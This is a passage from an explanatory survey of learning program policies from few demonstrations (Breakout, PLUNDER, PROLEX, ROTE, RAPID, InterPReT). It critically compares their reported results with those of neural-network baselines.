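Silver and colleagues learned their Breakout policy from a single 500-frame demonstration, in which the expert broke three bricks. The expert was their own simple program. It moves the paddle left if the ball is moving left and the paddle is not already to the left of the ball, moves it right under the mirrored conditions, and otherwise does nothing.

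The learned policy also broke three bricks within 500 frames in all ten new test instances, which differed in the ball's starting position and velocity. Each game then continued until the policy missed the ball. The average total was 8.80 bricks, with a standard deviation of 7.47.

The policy therefore kept working after more bricks had disappeared than in the demonstration, and in different places. But it did not fully copy the expert, who keeps the ball in play for several thousand frames. At the demonstrated rate of three bricks per 500 frames, 8.80 bricks correspond to only about 1,500 frames. The number of bricks also varied widely between games, as the large standard deviation shows. Every game reached at least three bricks, so some must have ended soon after 500 frames while others went on much longer. With ten games, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 3.5 to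 14 bricks.

The data was less scarce than the phrase "one demonstration" suggests. A demonstration of 500 frames contains 50 times as many expert actions as five demonstrations of Checkmate Tactic. The task also varies less, since the screen always has the same size and layout. The researchers also restricted the learner to four hand-picked pixel values, those for the paddle and the ball. This left it few ways to base its policy on the arrangement of the bricks, an irrelevant detail that could have stopped it from generalising. The researchers expect similar results from a larger search without the restriction, but they did not run it.

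### Demonstrations without action labels

In the grid games and in Breakout, the recording includes the expert's actions. A recording of a person driving a car contains noisy measurements of speed and acceleration but no labels such as "accelerate" or "brake", so the learner has to work out which action the driver intended. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built PLUNDER for this situation in *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations*.

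A PLUNDER policy is a list of rules for switching between actions, such as "if the car is accelerating and its speed is close to the limit, hold the speed constant". The conditions are probabilistic, so the policy becomes steadily more likely to switch as the speed passes a threshold. The learner sets both the threshold and how sharply the probability changes around it. The policy can therefore represent a driver who brakes a little earlier on some days than on others.

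If the learner knew the action labels, it could search for a program that fits them. If it knew the program, it could use it to guess the labels. It starts with neither, so PLUNDER alternates between the two, a method known as expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with a trivial policy that makes every possible switch with probability 0.1.
2. Use the current policy to generate many possible sequences of labels for each demonstration, and favour those that agree with the recorded measurements.
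3. Search for the program that makes these labels most probable, with a penalty for size.
4. Return to step 2 with the new program, and stop once it explains the demonstrations well enough.

Step 2 needs a user-supplied observation model that gives the probability of each measurement under each action. The policy matters in this step because a single measurement is unreliable. Suppose the only actions are "accelerate" and "hold speed", and one measurement in the middle of a long acceleration is five times as likely under "hold speed". Switching for one step and back has probability 0.1 × 0.1, compared with 0.9 × 0.9 for not switching, so it is 81 times less likely. The measurement's factor of five doesn't outweigh that, so PLUNDER treats it as noise. But three such measurements in a row, with no return to acceleration afterwards, favour a switch by a factor of 125, which outweighs the ninefold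 penalty for switching once.

Step 3 resembles the search for a logical program policy, but the programs also contain numbers. PLUNDER lists program sketches, which have blanks in place of the thresholds, and fills in the blanks by numerical optimisation. To save time, it considers only small changes to the previous program, such as adding a condition, removing one, or replacing "and" with "or". It also discards expressions that make no physical sense, such as a distance added to a speed.

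In one task, a car has to stop at a series of stop signs. After five rounds, PLUNDER had learned to stop accelerating near the maximum speed, and to brake when the estimated stopping distance approached the distance to the sign. The designers had supplied the function that estimates stopping distance, so PLUNDER only had to learn when to use it.

Xin and colleagues tested PLUNDER on three simulated driving tasks and two tasks for a simulated robot arm. For each task, they wrote a program by hand to generate 20 to 30 noisy demonstrations, then trained PLUNDER on half of them (10 to 15) and tested it on the rest. They also recorded people performing two of the driving tasks with a pair of joysticks.

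| Measure | PLUNDER | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action labels on test demonstrations | 95% | 19% above the best alternative, 2.7% below the handwritten program |
| Tasks completed, with 100 runs per policy | 90% | 17% above the best alternative |
| Average log-likelihood of the measurements (higher is better) | −0.33 | −0.93 for the best alternative, −0.20 for the handwritten program |

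Some of the alternatives show which parts of the method matter. One version labelled each time step separately with the action that best matched its measurement, then searched for a program as PLUNDER does. It did particularly badly because it fitted the noise. Another took its labels from step 2 with the trivial policy and ran the program search only once, which worked better than labelling each step separately but worse than repeating the loop. An earlier program learner that allowed only exact thresholds also did much worse than PLUNDER. Neural networks trained by behaviour cloning completed particularly few tasks, which Xin and colleagues attribute to compounding errors and too little training data. PLUNDER's lead was larger on the demonstrations recorded from people.

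Small errors matter less in driving than in Nim. A policy that brakes a moment late gets a few labels wrong, but the car may still stop in time, so a policy can complete most tasks without matching the expert at every step.

The tests show a milder form of transfer than the grid games do. The starting conditions were new and random, but the tasks kept the same structure, with no change comparable to a larger board. The handwritten experts chose among the same named actions as the learned programs, which made a good match easier to find than it might be with a human driver. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows exponentially with task complexity, and that the loop can settle on a program that no small change improves. To reduce the second risk, they run the search from several random starting points and let it fall back on very simple conditions.

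## Longer tasks: loops over actions and programs proposed by language models

Unlike logical program policies, PLUNDER's driving policies have a small memory, because each rule for switching actions depends on the current action as well as on the road. A chore such as tidying every room in a house needs more memory and also loops.

The loop inside `scanning` doesn't help, because it only moves a pointer across an unchanging board within one decision and returns yes or no. A loop over actions spans many decisions and changes the world on each pass, so the policy has to keep track of its progress.

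### Why repeated behaviour takes memory

A robot might have to walk to the left wall of a ten-cell corridor, then to the right wall, then back again. In the middle cells, the state looks the same on leftward and rightward trips but the correct action differs, so no combination of detectors can reproduce this behaviour. The demonstrations also give the learner contradictory labels, because "left" in any of these cells is a positive example on a leftward trip and an anti-demonstration on a rightward one.

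At best, a logical program policy can make the robot turn around at the walls and choose randomly between the two directions everywhere else. The robot then needs 81 steps on average to get from one wall to the other, instead of 9.

One bit of memory solves the problem. The robot has two modes, "heading left" and "heading right", and it changes mode when it reaches a wall. A policy of this kind is a finite state machine. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, define an agent in this way, with a starting mode and two functions:

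mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and then aₜ is drawn from π(mₜ)

Here m is the mode, o is what the agent observes and a is its action. The function u updates the mode, and π maps the mode to an action. For the corridor robot, u changes "heading left" to "heading right" when the observation shows a wall on the left.

Inala, Bastani, Tavares and Solar-Lezama (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, learned state machines for continuous control. Each mode has a simple rule for acting, such as steering at a constant angle, and each switch between modes has a short condition on the sensor readings. A car can then edge out of a tight parking space by alternating between "forward" and "back" as many times as needed. Nobody labels the modes, so Inala and colleagues used an optimiser with access to a simulator to find action sequences that solved individual instances, then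 fitted a state machine to those sequences. The optimiser also favoured sequences close to what the current state machine could produce, because a solution with no repeating pattern would have been little use for fitting one. The method therefore learned from a simulator and a goal rather than from recorded demonstrations.

PLUNDER's policies are also state machines, with the current action as the mode. For a chore with nested loops, a state machine soon becomes unwieldy, and an ordinary program is easier to write. The program's memory consists of the line it has reached and the current values of its variables.

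### From twelve actions to nested loops

*Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks (Extended Version)* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) presents PROLEX, a system that learns such programs from a single demonstration. In the paper's example, a hotel worker wants a robot to collect dirty sheets. The worker shows the task once, in two rooms. The first room has one dirty sheet and one clean sheet on the bed, and the second has two dirty ones.

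The worker takes 12 actions across two rooms. In the first, the worker goes to the room, opens the laundry bin, grabs the dirty sheet, puts it in the bin and closes the bin. In the second, the worker does the same, but puts two sheets in the bin, one at a time, before closing it.

PROLEX first replaces each object with its type, so that grabbing any sheet counts as the same action. With R for going to a room, O for opening a bin, G for grabbing a sheet, P for putting it in the bin and C for closing the bin, the demonstration becomes a string:

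R O G P C R O G P G P C

The system then looks for a regular expression that matches the string. A regular expression is a pattern in which a star means "any number of times" and a question mark means "once or not at all". One simple pattern is:

(R O (G P)\* C)\*

PROLEX translates each star into a "for each" loop and each question mark into an "if". This pattern matches the string but leads to the wrong program. A loop over the sheets would visit both sheets in the first room, and the worker took only one of them. A second pattern adds the missing "if":

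(R O ((G P)?)\* C)\*

As descriptions of strings, the two patterns are equivalent, because any string that matches one also matches the other. They differ only after translation into code, when PROLEX can compare the program's behaviour with what was in the rooms. The system therefore can't settle on one pattern from the string alone. It generates several, starting with the simplest, and tries to turn each into a working program. The program that Patton and colleagues want has one more loop, over beds:

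```
for each room:
    go to the room
    find a bin and open it
    for each bed here:
        for each sheet here:
            if the sheet is dirty and on top of the bed:
                grab the sheet
                put it in the bin
    close the bin
```

This program needs its memory. In a room with only clean sheets, the robot opens the bin, finds nothing to collect and closes it. The room now looks exactly as it did on arrival, so a policy without memory could not tell whether to open the bin again or leave.

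### Filling the blanks

A pattern fixes only the control flow (the arrangement of loops and conditions), leaving a program sketch with blanks for the things to loop over and the properties to test. PROLEX also adds lines that let the robot look before it acts, such as "find a bin", because a robot can't open a bin it hasn't located.

The blanks are hard to fill because the demonstration doesn't contain the answers. The worker never touched a bed, and no recorded action mentions dirt. Each blank could refer to any type of object in the home, or any property or relation.

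PROLEX gets suggestions from BERT, an early and fairly small language model that predicts missing words. PROLEX turns the unfinished program into rough English with gaps, and BERT scores the words that could fill each gap. In an illustration by Patton and colleagues, BERT gives "bed" a probability of 0.8 for the loop and "chair" 0.1. For the condition, it gives "dirty" 0.75, "folded" 0.2 and "white" 0.02. The search tries the most probable option first.

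PROLEX also discards unfinished programs that can't match the demonstration. For example, one version has no "if", and its innermost loop goes over sheets while the loop around it is still blank. Each room has two sheets, so each full run of the inner loop grabs two, and the total for each room is even whatever goes in the blank. The worker grabbed one sheet in the first room, so PROLEX can drop this version and every way of completing it. To check for such contradictions, it translates the unfinished program back into a regular expression, this time with exact repeat counts where they are known, and tests whether the demonstration still matches.

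The four sheets alone don't justify the loop over beds, because the shorter program "for each sheet, if it is dirty, put it in the bin" produces the same 12 actions. Objects the expert leaves alone can matter as much as those the expert handles. Here, the demonstration supports the longer program only if the rooms also contain something like a dirty sheet on a chair that the worker left alone.

### Forty chores in three homes

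Patton and colleagues tested PROLEX on 40 household chores in three simulated homes, making 120 problems with one demonstration each. The smallest home has 140 objects of 40 types, and the largest has 1,109 objects of 80 types. The demonstrations average 11 actions in the smallest home and 24 in the largest, where a few have more than 100.

Within 120 seconds, PROLEX found a program that reproduced the demonstration for 80% of the 120 problems. In 81% of those cases, the program was equivalent to one the researchers had written by hand. PROLEX therefore found a correct program for about 78 problems, or 65%. For about 18 others, it found a program that reproduced the demonstration but was wrong.

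The wrong programs had two main causes. If a home contained only one object of some type, the demonstration gave no reason to write a loop. If the demonstration acted on every object of a type, or on none, it gave no reason to write an "if". The share of correct programs rose with the size of the home, because fewer programs act on exactly the right objects when there are more of them. The extra objects also slow the search, however.

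Patton and colleagues also tested PROLEX with parts of the system switched off. Without sketches, it solved nothing. It lost 19% of the tasks without the check for impossible programs, 8% without BERT, and 24% without both. Its success thus depended mostly on the regular expressions and the logic, though the language model helped.

The demonstrations came from running the handwritten programs. This made the test easier, because the demonstrations contained no mistakes and the language could always express the right answer. The researchers had also left out 75 of the 100 tasks in one of their two sources because those tasks depended on precise arm movements.

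For comparison with PROLEX, GPT-3.5 had to write the whole program itself from the demonstration and a description of the home. It solved none of the problems. In toy homes it did well when it saw only the relevant objects, but adding ten irrelevant ones reduced its success rate to zero. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and newer systems have language models do much more of the work.

### Programs that predict another agent

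Jha and colleagues let a language model write complete Python programs. Their system, ROTE, watches an agent for about 20 steps and predicts what it will do next. It does not control anything. The programs are models of somebody else's behaviour, though the inference has the same form as learning a policy from one short demonstration:

1. A language model reads the observed steps and writes 30 programs, each of which keeps its own internal state.
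2. ROTE runs every program on the observed states and compares its actions with the agent's. A matching action has probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.
3. It multiplies these probabilities together, then multiplies the result by a prior for the program.
4. It replaces programs that got none of the steps right, with at most two attempts.
5. The remaining programs predict the next action by a weighted vote.

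The noise term and the vote resemble those of Silver and colleagues. With six possible actions and ε set to 0.1 for illustration, a match contributes a factor of 0.9 and a miss a factor of 0.02, so each match in place of a miss multiplies a program's weight by 45. Before the prior is applied, a program that gets all 20 steps right therefore outweighs one that gets 15 right by a factor of about 185 million.

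The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, computed one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Longer programs tend to get lower priors, as they do under a grammar. But the language model computes these probabilities with the observed steps as input, so the observations count twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in Construction, a grid world where agents patrol or carry coloured blocks, and in Partnr, a simulated household. They wrote ten scripts for the Construction agents, including a left-right patrol like the corridor robot's, and asked ten people to act out the same scripts in their own way. In Partnr, language models controlled the agents, and ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

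| What ROTE predicted | ROTE's accuracy | Best alternative with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% |
| People acting out scripts, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% |
| Household agents, next tool | 54% | 33% |

Guessing among six actions would be right 17% of the time, so ROTE's accuracy on people was about twice that. ROTE also did better than a neural network trained by behaviour cloning on hundreds of other runs by the same scripted agents.

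In the transfer test, ROTE observed a scripted agent for 20 steps on one map, then predicted the agent's next ten actions on a different map, with the programs and their weights frozen. Accuracy fell but stayed clearly above that of every alternative. Writing the programs takes time, but each later prediction only requires running code, whereas a language model that predicts actions directly has to generate a new answer at every step.

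Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to make the same predictions, and describe ROTE's accuracy as human-level. For the scripted agents, this claim rests on finding no significant difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that the two are equal. The averages also obscure that ROTE was better at predicting repetitive patterns, such as walking in an L shape, while people were better at predicting tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner. People also had the advantage of seeing three example runs first.

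These accuracies would be far too low for control, but predictions that are right half the time can help a robot keep out of someone's way. ROTE also predicts from states the real agent reached, so its mistakes don't lead it into unfamiliar states.

Jha and colleagues compared free-form code with code that had to follow an explicit list of modes and switches. The restriction made little difference for the scripted agents, which really were state machines. For the household agents, it reduced accuracy from 54% to 44% with one language model and raised it from 44% to 51% with another, though the margins of error were wide.

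### Programs that return a goal

In the system that Zandonati and colleagues built for a robot arm, the learned program takes a description of the scene and returns a specification for a planner, instead of choosing actions itself. The specification language has three constructions: make some conditions true, satisfy several specifications in order, and keep a condition true throughout. The program can be any Python function, so it can count objects, filter them or loop over them. To put utensils in a pot in order of size, for example, it uses a loop that adds subgoals to a list one at a time. The planner then works out the grasps and movements, which may be completely different from those in the demonstration.

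The planner scores a goal partly by computing what else the person could have done. Suppose the person carries a mug to the left side of the table before setting it on a coaster. The detour is evidence that the left side was a subgoal if a direct route was free. If a box blocked that route, a sensible person would have taken the detour even without that subgoal.

Zandonati and colleagues give vague goals a lower score than specific ones. They start from a weak goal, such as "put the mug down somewhere", add one requirement at a time, and measure what fraction of the efficient ways to meet the weaker goal also meet the stronger one. For example, if 40% of the efficient ways to put the mug down leave it on the coaster, and 5% of those also keep it upright all the way, then 2% meet both requirements. A demonstration that meets both therefore favours the specific goal by a factor of 50. They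 add requirements one at a time because a random sample of ways to meet the vague goal might include none that meet the specific one.

The system passes the scores back to the language model, along with notes on which subgoals failed, and the model proposes better programs. This continues for several rounds.

In a two-dimensional test with simulated blocks, Zandonati and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which the language model revised its programs without the planner's scores.

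| Tasks and demonstrations | Full system | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks that also need conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

The numbers are success rates on new scenes. Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the full system's success rate on spatial tasks but helped the other version little, which suggests that the system needs the scoring to use the extra evidence.

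The gains of 34 and 28 percentage points on the real robot arm come from only four tasks. The system inferred the right program for three of them and the alternatives for none, so one more failure would have lowered its score from 75% to 50%. Success on new scenes rose from 42% with one demonstration to 57% with three, although the paper also gives 57% for a single demonstration. These rates measure how often the planned behaviour would achieve the goal in a reconstructed scene. On the physical arm, some plans failed because the gripper missed or dropped an object.

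### Coding agents and untrained teachers

In *RAPID*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write the movements as well, instead of relying on a planner with ready-made ones. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. The agent received one visual demonstration by a person and a description of the task in words.

The tasks involve objects that the gripper can't grasp at first, so the robot has to push, flip or topple them. RAPID divides the demonstration into phases and writes a success test for each one. It also builds a simulated copy of the scene and generates variants with different sizes, positions and friction. For each phase, the agent writes a small optimisation problem instead of a fixed movement, for example "turn this object by this angle against that wall". It revises the code until it passes in every variant, then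 joins the phases. The program calculates distances between objects when it runs, so a push that has to end in front of a wall does so even if the wall has moved.

Liu and colleagues tested eight tasks on 50 new scenes each, in simulation.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| RAPID | 76% |
| RAPID without scene variants | 53% |
| Another coding agent, CaP-Agent0 | 15% |
| The same kind of program, written without running it | 1% |

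The comparison favoured CaP-Agent0 in one way, since it received the true success signal and could revise its program in each test scene. RAPID had to write its own success tests, and its finished programs stayed fixed. The last row shows that a good program format was of little use unless the agent could test what it wrote. The scene variants served much like extra demonstrations, because a program that works in one scene by coincidence is likely to fail in another. The agent can detect this without asking the expert for more data.

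In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), a teacher gives instructions such as "slow down before turns" and also drives a car in a racing game. A language model turns the instructions into the structure of a policy, a small network in which every part has a meaning, such as "target speed", and the demonstrations determine the numerical weights. The policy is a formula rather than a program with loops, but its sparse structure lets it ignore many irrelevant features of the driving. Zhu, Oh and Simmons tested the system with people who mostly had little or no experience of developing AI.

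In a study with 34 people, half used this system and half taught an ordinary neural network by demonstration alone. Both groups could keep teaching until they were satisfied. The two kinds of policy drove about equally fast on the training track from a normal start, averaging 51 and 50 on the game's speed scale. The policies with instructions were about 8 points faster both on unseen tracks and from awkward starting positions, and 11 points faster when the researchers added noise to the controls.

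Zhu and colleagues report that people needed 5,455 demonstrations with instructions and 9,699 without. These must be recorded time steps, since nobody could drive thousands of runs in a session of about half an hour. At the game's 25 steps per second, they are roughly four and six minutes of driving. Instructions were an extra source of information, so the experiment doesn't show that the structured policy learns more from demonstrations alone. The instructions can't override the demonstrations, so if a teacher says "go fast" while driving slowly, the policy learns to drive slowly.

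### A pretrained model as the prior

These systems need much less hand design than a logical program policy. RAPID's agent, for example, started from the robot's basic control functions and wrote its own routines for pushing and flipping. But people still decide what the program can observe. InterPReT receives the position and angle of each stretch of track ahead, and PROLEX receives a complete list of objects with their properties.

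The new prior also depends on the meaning of names, which a grammar ignores. In the Nim grammar, "stick" and "empty" are equally probable, and renaming them would change nothing. BERT gives "dirty" a higher probability than "white" because of what people write about laundry. Suppose that every dirty sheet in the two hotel rooms happened to be white and the clean one blue. Conditions on dirt and on colour would then fit the demonstration equally well, and a grammar would give no reason to prefer either. The language model would favour "dirty", which is very probably what the worker meant. In a hotel that washes its white sheets separately, the same bias would produce the wrong program, and the demonstration would not reveal the error.

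How much a bad preference matters depends on what the language model does. In PROLEX, the model only decides the order of the search. If it ranks the right word last, the search takes longer but will still reach every program within its limits, given enough time. In ROTE, a program that the model never writes can't be selected, however well it would have fitted. If 5% of the model's programs behave correctly, 30 independent attempts will all fail 21% of the time. If only 1% do, they will all fail 74% of the time. Feedback between rounds, as in the robot systems, improves the odds by changing what the model writes next.

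A designer can also check a grammar's prior in advance by working out by hand how much more probable one detector is than another, and can change the grammar if the result seems wrong. For a language model, a researcher with access to the token probabilities can calculate the prior of a particular program, but can't list the most probable programs or explain why they are probable. A language model's prior is also hard to adjust. Zandonati and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the large external models they use can't learn from the robot's own data.

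The Occam bound allows such a prior if the learner fixes it before seeing the demonstrations. For a program with prior probability p, ln(1/p) replaces L ln 2 in the bound. If a model would write the right program half the time before seeing any examples, the requirement falls from about 750 examples to about 74, at the same 5% error rate and 5% risk. ROTE's prior doesn't qualify, because the language model reads the observations first.

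With a prior that strong, it would be unclear what the demonstration contributed. Patrolling agents, racing cars and household chores are all common subjects in the text and code that language models learn from. Jha and colleagues argue that their comparison with people was fair partly because the training data contains many grid worlds and programs for agents. When such a system produces a correct program from one example, it may have inferred the rule from that example or matched it to a task from its training data. Both can be useful to someone with a robot, but only inferring the rule is few-shot learning in the sense of the grid-game experiments.

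The existing results are mixed. Liu and colleagues also ran RAPID on a set of ordinary grasping tasks with no demonstrations, only a description and one practice scene. It succeeded on between 53% and 100% of trials, depending on the type of task. They did not run the eight pushing and flipping tasks without the demonstration, so its contribution there is unknown. Zhu and colleagues found that when their language model designed the policy's structure without the teacher's instructions, the model's own assumptions about driving were not enough, and the resulting policies drove significantly worse even though they used the same demonstrations.

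A sharper test would use demonstrations that go against the familiar version of a task, such as a hotel worker who collects only the clean sheets, or a game whose objects have meaningless names. A grammar-based learner would do equally well on both versions if the programs were the same length. If a language model needed many more demonstrations for the unfamiliar version, the difference would measure how much of its apparent learning had come from pretraining.

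## Testing the program against neural networks

A hand-built language restricts what a learner can find, so it is only worth using if a neural network can't do as well with the same demonstrations. Silver and colleagues compared the two on their six grid games, and their program policies clearly beat three kinds of network with ten demonstrations or fewer. This result is about how much data each learner needs, and the evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that programs transfer and networks don't. When other researchers retrained the losing networks from several well-known comparisons with different inputs or rewards, much of the gap disappeared.

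### Three networks and how they failed

All three networks learned by behaviour cloning and use convolutional filters. A filter is a small square of weights that slides over the board and computes the same weighted sum at every position.

The simplest network is a single 3 × 3 filter, which uses a cell and its eight neighbours to determine whether to click that cell. Outside Nim, it couldn't fit the demonstrations and won almost none of the games it had trained on.

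Nim is the exception because one weighted sum can express its tactic. Suppose the filter has separate inputs for sticks and empty cells, both zero off the board. It can add one point if the clicked cell is a stick and one for each empty cell directly to its left or right, then subtract one for each empty cell diagonally below. Only one side of the clicked cell is ever on the board, so the total reaches 2 only when the clicked cell is a stick, the cell beside it is empty and the diagonal cell is not. These five weights express the same rule as the two clauses in the levelling program.

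In Checkmate Tactic, the expert clicks the queen and then the cell between the two kings. The area around that cell usually looks the same before and after the expert selects the queen, so the demonstrations label the same pattern "don't click" in the first state and "click" in the next.

The standard convolutional network had the opposite problem. It overfitted badly, winning every training game but failing on new ones. Its last layer has a separate output, with its own weights, for each possible click, so training on a click in one cell does little to improve that layer's output for another cell with the same surroundings. A 20 × 20 board needs 400 outputs. Five demonstrations of Checkmate Tactic contain ten clicks, so at least 390 of those outputs are never the correct one during training.

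The fully convolutional network stacks eight layers of 3 × 3 filters, with no fully connected layer. It scores every cell with the same weights, so what it learns in one corner applies everywhere. It fitted the training data almost perfectly and generalised better than the standard network in Nim, Checkmate Tactic, Reach for the Star and Fence In, but it still performed far worse than the program policies.

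To measure the difference, Silver and colleagues trained both of these networks on up to 5,000 demonstrations of two games.

| Demonstrations needed to win every test game | Nim | Checkmate Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Logical program policy | 5 or fewer | 5 or fewer |
| Fully convolutional network | 100 | 500 |
| Standard convolutional network | 1,000 | 5,000 |

From these numbers, they conclude that program policies need 20 to 1,000 times less data. The figure of five comes from the best of ten training sets. Using all 11 training demonstrations instead gives ratios from about 9 to about 455. Even needing about 9 times less data saves a lot of work for someone recording demonstrations by hand.

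Sharing weights across the board explains much of the difference, since it reduced the number of demonstrations needed tenfold in both games. Rotating and reflecting the board might reduce it further by turning each Checkmate Tactic demonstration into eight. If the copies were as useful as new demonstrations, the fully convolutional network would need about 63 originals instead of 500. The program's language has no built-in symmetry either, so program learning might also benefit from the copies.

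Both networks eventually won every test game, so they can learn these tactics. However, the test boards came from the same range of sizes as the training boards, so the experiment doesn't show how either network would play on a board 100 cells wide.

### What eight layers can see

A fully convolutional network can run on a board of any size, but each score depends on a limited area. After one layer, the value at a cell depends on a 3 × 3 square around it. The second layer combines a 3 × 3 square of those values, each of which reaches one cell further, so its output depends on a 5 × 5 square. Every layer adds one cell on each side, so k layers cover a square of

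(2k + 1) × (2k + 1) cells.

With eight layers, the network's score for a cell depends only on the 17 × 17 square centered on that cell, which extends eight cells in every direction. If two boards match inside that square, the network gives the cell the same score on both, whatever the network's weights are.

This rules out two kinds of detector from the five-method language. One is a scan that needs more than eight steps. A queen at (1, 1) is in the corner of the network's window when it scores a click on (9, 9), but outside the window when it scores a click on (10, 10). A scan across a 20 × 20 board can take 19 steps, so a network would need 19 layers to match it. On a 100 × 100 board, it would need 99.

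The other is a detector that uses `at_cell_with_value` to start from an object too far from the click. In Chase and Reach for the Star, the arrow keys are cells on the board, and the right key depends on where the stick figure or robot stands. A figure nine cells away can't affect the network's score for a key. The star is between 2 and 11 rows above the robot, and at three of those ten heights it is also too far from the robot's row for the network to detect.

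Silver and colleagues chose eight layers to suit the distances they expected the games to involve, and the resulting limit on the network's range doesn't explain every failure. In Checkmate Tactic, the queen can be more than eight cells from the cell between the kings, so the network's score for that cell can't always reflect whether the expert has selected her. A policy that clicks the highest-scoring cell can still win by giving an unselected queen the highest score and the cell between the kings the second highest. Selecting the queen changes her cell's value, so her score drops and the cell between the kings comes first. The network won every test game after 500 demonstrations, so it failed with five because it had too little data, not because of its limited range.

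### The same features, a different learner

The program's success may come mostly from the detectors, in which case any learner would succeed with them. To test this, Silver and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network, with two layers of 100 units, to predict from the outputs of the first 10,000 detectors whether the expert would make a given click. A second version added an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the network's weights and so favors setting most of them to zero. Both versions learned from all 11 demonstrations.

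| Game | Program policy | Network on the same detectors | With L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Checkmate Tactic | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Chase | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Stop the Fall | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Reach for the Star | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Fence In | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The network could have represented the winning policies. One unit can compute an "and" clause with n detectors by adding up their outputs (counting 1 − f for a negated detector f), subtracting n − 1, and replacing a negative result with zero. This gives 1 if every part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the clause outputs then gives the "or". The largest of the six policies, for Chase, contains 97 detectors, so it has at most 97 clauses and fits in 100 units.

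The network failed because training didn't produce those weights. Its first layer alone has a million weights, but 11 demonstrations of Checkmate Tactic contain only 22 expert clicks. Many detectors also give identical outputs on every training example. A decision tree picks one of them, while a network tends to spread its weight across all of them. On a new board these detectors can give different outputs, and those that matched by coincidence can outweigh the relevant one.

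An L1 penalty should help the network ignore useless detectors, but it doesn't favour the simpler of two duplicates. If two detectors give the same answers, the penalty is the same whichever one the network keeps, even if one checks a neighbouring cell and the other is an obscure nested scan. This doesn't explain why the penalty made the results worse. The penalty may have been too strong for the network to learn much.

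Across the six games, the network won 23 of 54 test instances without the penalty and 10 with it. Decision trees using the same detectors won 47, even when the scoring ignored the grammar's prior. The detectors alone are not enough, and choosing a few of them seems to matter more than scoring them by simplicity.

That second conclusion is less secure than it appears, because the trees had another advantage. The search gave them the detectors a few at a time, simplest first, and a new policy replaced an old one only if it scored higher. Without the prior, policies that fit the demonstrations equally well tie, so the search keeps the earlier ones, which use simple detectors. The network received all 10,000 detectors at once. A cleaner experiment would give the network only the first 1,000, which are enough for the tree learner to win in Nim, Checkmate Tactic and Chase. If the network still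 failed, the trees' sparsity would explain their better results.

### Retraining the networks that lost

In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues made the best challenge to claims about transfer by revisiting published comparisons in car racing, the Karel grid world and parking. They suspected that the networks had lost because of how the original researchers trained them.

In the racing simulator, the network earned this reward at each moment:

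V (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. With the original reward, where β = 1, going faster on the centre line increases the reward as long as the car points within 45° of the track's direction. With β = 0.5, the limit falls to about 27°, which strengthens the incentive to slow down for a bend. Most of the networks that learned their training track with β = 0.5 also completed the new tracks, where all the original networks had crashed.

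The lap times only partly support Rajabpour and colleagues' conclusion that the programs transferred because they drove slowly. On the easier training track, the program took 1:01, compared with 0:54 for the original network and 1:17 for the cautious networks. Its speed was therefore much closer to that of the networks that crashed than to that of the ones that transferred. On the harder training track, the cautious networks were faster than the program (2:24 against 2:38), as they were on both new tracks. Both slow and fairly fast drivers can transfer, so speed can't be the only factor.

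The cautious reward also made learning unreliable, and most networks never learned their training track. This is less of a problem because a researcher can discard those networks without testing them on any new track.

The Karel comparison comes from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper's system, LEAPS, learns to represent programs as points in a continuous space, then searches that space for a program that earns a high reward. The table gives average rewards, out of a maximum of 1, first on the small training grids and then on 100 × 100 grids.

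| Task | LEAPS program | Network with the full grid | Recurrent network, narrow view | Simple network, narrow view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
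| Collect every marker | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The last column comes from Rajabpour and colleagues. Their simple network transferred perfectly on four tasks and beat the program on two of them. Neither the network nor the program could collect every marker on a large grid.

The recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, did badly even on small grids, although it had the same narrow view as the programs. It had to learn from rewards alone what to remember, whereas the simple network received the memory it needed, its last action, as an input. On a staircase, for example, the last action shows whether the network is going up or down.

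The full-grid network's zeros show that it failed to learn on the 100 × 100 grid, so they aren't evidence about transfer from smaller grids. The network's input size depends on the grid, so one trained on a small grid couldn't run on a larger one. Trivedi and colleagues instead trained a new network from scratch at 100 × 100, where an untrained robot rarely finds a reward.

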